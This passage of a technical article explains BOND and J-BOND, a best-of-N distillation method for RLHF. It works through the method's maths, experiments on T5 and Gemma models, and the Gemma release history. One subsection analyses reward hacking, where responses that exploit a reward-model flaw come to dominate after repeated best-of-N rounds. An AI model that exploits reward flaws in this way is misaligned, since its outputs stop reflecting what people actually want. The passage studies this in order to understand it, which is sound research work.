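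Iterative BOND reaches the same result through repeated best-of-2 steps. In a knockout tournament with eight responses, each round keeps the better response from each pair and passes it to the next round. Three rounds leave the best of the eight, so best-of-2 applied three times equals best-of-8. The chance that the best of two draws falls at or below quantile q is q². Repeating the selection squares this to q⁴ and then q⁸, which is the chance that all eight draws fall at or below q. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

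The method therefore keeps N small and uses an anchor, a copy of the policy that is initially the reference policy. It trains the policy towards the anchor's best-of-2 distribution for a while, replaces the anchor with the improved policy, and repeats. Quantiles are now relative to the anchor's responses, so a response that was above average early in training may be below average later. The policy can keep improving without the developer fixing a total N in advance.

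But the penalty also keeps getting weaker. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-N selection, if nothing restrains it, converges to the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest reward, in their original proportions. RLHF would give the same result with a vanishingly small penalty. The policy therefore keeps any response that the reward model wrongly places at the top and drops everything ranked lower. Yang and colleagues also showed that if some of the original reference policy is mixed back in at every round, the process settles at a point where a KL penalty still applies. Iterative BOND has no such pull towards the original model, so in practice the developer has to decide when to stop instead of choosing N.

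### J-BOND, the practical algorithm

J-BOND (the J is for Jeffreys) is the version that Sessa and colleagues recommend for large models. Generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training, so J-BOND uses only three responses per prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. For the forward KL, fine-tune the policy on whichever anchor response scores higher.
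3. For the backward KL, give the policy's response a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Subtract log(π / π_anchor) and use the result in a policy gradient.
4. Add a further penalty, γ · KL(π ‖ π_anchor), to keep the policy close to the anchor.
5. Update the policy, then move the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's.

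The penalty in step 3 has a strength of 1 because 1/(N − 1) = 1 when N = 2. The extra penalty in step 4 slows the policy's movement but does not tie it to the original reference policy, because the anchor moves too. With the backward KL alone, the best policy would multiply the anchor's probabilities by q^(1/(1+γ)) instead of q, so γ = 1 would weaken the selection from q to its square root. The paper's pseudocode gives this extra penalty the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor, but the equation for the objective has the correct sign.

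Step 5 replaces the sudden anchor updates of iterative BOND with a gradual one:

θ_anchor ← (1 − η) · θ_anchor + η · θ_policy.

With η = 0.02, the anchor moves 2% of the remaining distance at each step, which is roughly as fast as copying the policy every 50 steps. Averaging the weights this way also smooths out some of the noise in individual updates.

The unusual reward in step 3 is needed because two anchor responses say very little about a quantile. The estimated quantile could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is unusable. Sessa and colleagues instead chose a reward that is right on average for a median response. If the policy's response is at quantile q of the anchor's distribution, each anchor response beats it with probability 1 − q, and both do with probability (1 − q)². If losing to both earns a reward of α, the expected reward is α(1 − q)². At the median, this should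 equal log 0.5:

α · (1 − 0.5)² = log 0.5, so α = 4 · log 0.5 = −log 16.

The table compares the expected reward with the log quantile it is meant to approximate.

| Quantile q | True reward, log q | Expected J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |

The approximation is good for most responses but fails for the worst ones. The log quantile falls without limit as q approaches 0, while the J-BOND reward never goes below −2.77, which limits how strongly J-BOND can suppress a very bad response. Under true best-of-2 selection, a response at quantile 0.01 gets 2% of the weight of a median response, but under the J-BOND reward it would get about 13%. The backward part can reduce the ratio of a response's probability to the best response's probability by at most a factor of 16 from its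 value under the anchor.

The J-BOND reward also barely distinguishes good responses from excellent ones, since neither often loses to both anchor responses. Sessa and colleagues tried giving a separate reward to responses that beat only one anchor, but saw no benefit. These errors affect only the backward KL. The forward part trains on real best-of-2 winners, so it doesn't have this bias, and repeated rounds can keep reducing the probability of bad responses.

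### A link to the posterior over rationales

BOND and TRICE come from different lines of research, but their targets coincide in one case. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Sessa and colleagues make this connection, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. Suppose the reward is 1 for a rationale that leads to the correct answer and 0 for any other, and best-of-N sampling breaks ties at random. Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly. At least one of the N rationales is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When that happens, the random tie-break picks among the correct ones in proportion to how often the model writes them. A correct rationale z therefore has probability

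π_BoN(z) = [1 − (1 − p)^N] · π_ref(z) / p.

As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 for any question the model has some chance of getting right, so the whole expression approaches π_ref(z) / p, the reference model's posterior over rationales.

In the earlier four-rationale example, p = 0.4 and the two correct rationales have posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.22, and best-of-16 matches the posterior to two decimal places. Yang and colleagues' result about repeated selection gives the same limit because the highest-reward responses here are the correct ones.

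The convergence is slow on hard questions. If the model is right 1% of the time, best-of-N sampling needs about 460 attempts to find a correct rationale with 99% probability. J-BOND's backward KL would also help little on such questions, because a wrong rationale gets the negative reward only if both anchor rationales are correct. At a 1% success rate, that happens once in 10,000 times.

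## What the experiments and the Gemma models show about BOND

Sessa and colleagues judged BOND mainly by plotting the reward model's score against the KL divergence from the reference policy. A method does well if it raises the score a lot while changing the policy little. This measures how efficiently the method optimises the reward model, but not whether people prefer the results.

### Summarising news articles

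The first experiments used XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. The policy was T5, an older Google language model, already fine-tuned on example summaries. The reward model was another T5 that scored whether the article supported the summary, so the reward measured factual consistency rather than overall quality.

Sessa and colleagues trained with the forward KL alone, the backward KL alone and an equal mix of the two, for N = 4, 8 and 16. They drew 32 responses per prompt to estimate both divergences between each policy and the best-of-N distribution. The mix reduced both divergences, while neither KL alone did. The mix also reached about the same average log quantile as the backward KL, while the forward KL's was lower, as the theory predicts.

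They then compared BOND at fixed values of N with iterative BOND, which used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps. The fixed runs levelled off, starting with the smallest N, while the iterative runs kept improving. But at the same distance from the reference policy, both had about the same reward. Iteration therefore made training more flexible but did not improve the trade-off between reward and distance on this task.

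A smaller experiment with N = 8 tested the language model that predicts quantiles. Although this model learned from only one reference response per prompt, BOND did about as well with the model's predictions as with quantiles estimated by counting.

### J-BOND on Gemma 2B and 7B

For J-BOND, the researchers switched to first-generation Gemma models with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained these on conversational prompts, using a large reward model. Their main comparison, on the 7B model, was with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm that makes a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline. REINFORCE generated two responses per prompt and used the reward of each as the baseline for the other. The researchers ran it with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

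The REINFORCE results depended heavily on the penalty. Weaker penalties produced more reward and more drift. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training while its KL divergence grew steadily, and its reward at a given divergence was higher than that of any of the four REINFORCE runs.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective has the highest average reward that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. J-BOND's lead must therefore come from better optimisation rather than a better target, and the REINFORCE runs must have fallen short of their optimum. J-BOND also generated three responses per prompt, while REINFORCE generated two, so J-BOND used more computation per training step.

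Other runs tested J-BOND's components. On the 7B model, a moving-average anchor gave the same reward as an anchor updated every 50 steps, with much less drift. Of five mixtures of the two KL divergences, an equal mix gave the best trade-off between reward and drift. On the 2B model, moving the anchor faster made the reward rise faster, and a stronger extra penalty slowed the drift and improved the trade-off.

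### Benchmark scores and an AI judge

In the abstract of the July 2024 version, Sessa and colleagues claimed improvements on several benchmarks but published no scores. The 2025 conference version includes the scores and comparisons judged by Google's Gemini model, but no human ratings. Gemini compared each tuned Gemma 7B's answers with those of three models from the French company Mistral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

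| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gemini's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (%) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics (%) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (%) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND is ahead on all seven lines, and Sessa and colleagues call the improvement consistent and significant. "Significant" seems too strong for the judge's scores, which differ by at most 0.03 on a three-point scale and come without error margins. The GSM8K result is more convincing because the 8.8-point gap is about 116 questions. On GPQA, the REINFORCE model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

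The researchers evaluated several checkpoints from each method and reported the best. They gave no scores for the reference policy, so the table doesn't show whether either method improved on the model it started from.

### Does ranking prevent reward over-optimisation?

The conference version still doesn't test the conjecture that BOND resists reward over-optimisation better than standard RLHF. A good test would track a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, as training continued, to see whether it fell while the reward rose. The benchmark table can't show this because choosing the best checkpoint hides any later decline.

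Best-of-N sampling depends only on how responses rank, but it can still over-optimise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, cite earlier work showing that reward hacking can make best-of-N output worse when N is too large.

Ranking helps limit reward hacking when N is small, but not after many rounds of best-of-N. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and outscore all the others. Best-of-N returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64. After ten rounds of best-of-2, getting such a response is almost certain.

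In ordinary RLHF, the effect of a flaw depends on how many points it adds to a response's score. If the other responses all score about the same and β = 1, a flaw that adds 5 points raises the share of bad responses from 1% to 60%, but one that adds 0.1 points raises it only to 1.1%. Ranking therefore protects against a few greatly inflated scores, but it can make small errors at the top of the ranking matter more.

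J-BOND's reward also has a floor, so it keeps only part of the log-quantile reward's protection against very bad responses. The current evidence makes the conjecture plausible for reward models that occasionally give absurdly high scores, but gives little reason to expect it to hold for every kind of error.

### Rival and successor methods

The closest alternative to BOND is variational best-of-N, which uses only the backward KL and a fixed N. Amini and colleagues report that it beat standard KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In their controlled-generation task, it was more often than other methods on the frontier between reward and KL divergence, where no competing method earned more reward for the same divergence. In summarisation, it earned high rewards across a range of sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are.

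Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with their own version of variational best-of-N on Gemma 7B, with N set to 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off. The comparison probably understates what variational best-of-N can do. The original method estimates each quantile from several samples. The researchers considered this impractical with millions of prompts, so they used J-BOND's crude two-sample reward instead. That reward suits a moving anchor because the policy stays close to the anchor, and a typical response loses to both samples about a quarter of the time. With samples from a fixed reference policy, a response at quantile 0.9 loses to both only 1% of the time, so the reward carries little information once the policy has improved.

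BoNBoN, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch introduced in 2024, also fine-tunes the policy on the best of N responses. It uses direct preference optimisation instead of BOND's backward KL, training the policy to favour the best response over the worst. Gui and colleagues also analysed the win rate, the chance that a response beats one from the reference policy. Pukdee and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher win rate than best-of-N.

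Best-of-N comes very close to the highest win rate possible at its divergence from the reference policy, but does not quite reach it. The win rate is the average reward quantile, so the best policy is the RLHF solution with the quantile itself as the reward. At the divergence of best-of-2, that policy would win 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. For best-of-4 the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%. This leaves little room to improve on BOND's target by this measure, although a win still means a higher score from the reward model.

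In *Faster WIND*, Yang and colleagues say that iterative BOND needs too many samples and too much computation to be practical. They show that it is closely related to self-play alignment, in which a model learns by competing against versions of itself, and use this connection to develop a faster alternative. Their criticism applies most clearly to the general iterative scheme, since J-BOND already needs only three responses per prompt.

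Pukdee and colleagues study best-of-N at an earlier stage, when developers collect comparisons to train the reward model. A common approach pairs the best of N responses with a rejected one. Increasing N makes the difference within each pair clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the main constraint.

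One of their theorems has a consequence for BOND that follows from combining the two papers' formulas. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the reference policy, the trained reward model converges to log(π_BoN / π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. With no ties, this equals

(N − 1) · log q(y) + constant,

which is BOND's log-quantile reward on a larger scale. Ordinary RLHF with this reward model and β = 1 would therefore have the best-of-N distribution as its exact solution, with no need to estimate quantiles during training. In practice, developers usually take both responses from the same N candidates, and the result then holds only approximately, though more closely as N grows.

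### From Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 4

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND was the algorithm behind Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. They removed this statement from the conference version. *RecurrentGemma* (2024) offers some support for the claim. It describes a model that replaces part of the usual Gemma architecture with a fixed-size memory, and mentions "a novel RLHF algorithm" without naming it. All six members of its RLHF team are also authors of BOND.

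Human raters compared RecurrentGemma with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on about 1,000 prompts that tested instruction-following and about 400 that tested safety. Counting ties as half a win, the 9B model won 59.3% of the instruction comparisons and 59.9% of the safety ones. The 2B model won 43.7% and 59.8%. Both models were tuned with J-BOND, but neither was compared with a version tuned with another algorithm, so the results don't isolate J-BOND's effect.

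For Gemma 2, the Gemma team used an RLHF algorithm "similar" to Gemma 1.1's, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). This points to J-BOND, though the team doesn't name it. The reward model was new, about ten times the size of the policy, and better suited to long conversations. The team also averaged the weights of models from different training runs.

Human raters then held conversations with the models in 500 scenarios, averaging 8.4 user turns each, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Gemma 1.1 7B scored 3.32, Gemma 2 2B 3.64, Gemma 2 9B 4.04 and Gemma 2 27B 4.20. The improvement is weak evidence of BOND's effect because Gemma 1.1 was trained with a similar algorithm, and other changes are more likely causes. The team had trained Gemma 2 9B to match a larger model's predictions, and had added new prompts and many answers written by a larger model to the post-training data. Even before post-training,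 Gemma 2 9B scored 68.6% on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% for the first Gemma 7B.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement-learning phase used "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP, but doesn't describe the improvements. WARM trains several reward models and averages their weights into one. WARP merges the weights of several policies trained with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from averaged reward models, from running the model's code and from checking its answers to mathematics problems. The last of these is the sort of training signal that TRICE uses, so Gemma 3's training combined that signal with BOND.

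Gemma 3 27B scored 50.0% on the MATH benchmark before post-training and 89.0% after it, while Gemma 2 27B went from 42.1% to 55.6%. The tests before and after post-training used different prompts, but the gap between the two models grew so much that post-training probably accounts for most of the final gap. BOND's share is unknown because post-training also included distillation from a larger instruction-tuned model. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Gemma 3 27B led Gemma 2 27B by 118 points, which corresponds to winning about two votes in three.

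The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) has very little on reinforcement learning. It describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It does not name BOND, WARM or WARP, list the rewards or explain how the reasoning was trained. BOND may well still be part of the process, but the only evidence for that is the word "similar". Gemma 4's gains over Gemma 3 therefore can't count as evidence for BOND, even large ones such as the rise from 20.8% (Gemma 3 27B) to 89.2% (Gemma 4 31B) on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

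### Hoffman's place in the contributor lists

*Gemma 2* lists "Matt Hoffman" among 28 core contributors, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists the same name among its other contributors. No Hoffman is listed for *RecurrentGemma*, Gemma 4, or the WARM and WARP papers. The bibliography site researchr credits Sessa and colleagues' paper to "Matthew Hoffman 0002", a label that distinguishes him from a namesake but doesn't give a middle initial.

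His listing as a core contributor to Gemma 2 suggests he had a larger role in it than in Gemma 3, though neither report explains how the team assigned the categories. He may well have worked on post-training, since twelve of the other core contributors to Gemma 2 are also BOND authors, but the list doesn't divide people by task and may include people who worked on other parts of the model. The BOND paper doesn't list each author's contribution either, so he could have contributed ideas, code, experiments or some combination.

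Hoffman's absence from the Gemma 4 list is just as hard to interpret. Thirteen of BOND's 20 authors are core contributors to Gemma 4, and two more are contributors. Hoffman is one of the five who are not listed. He could have changed projects, left the company or done work that the team did not credit.
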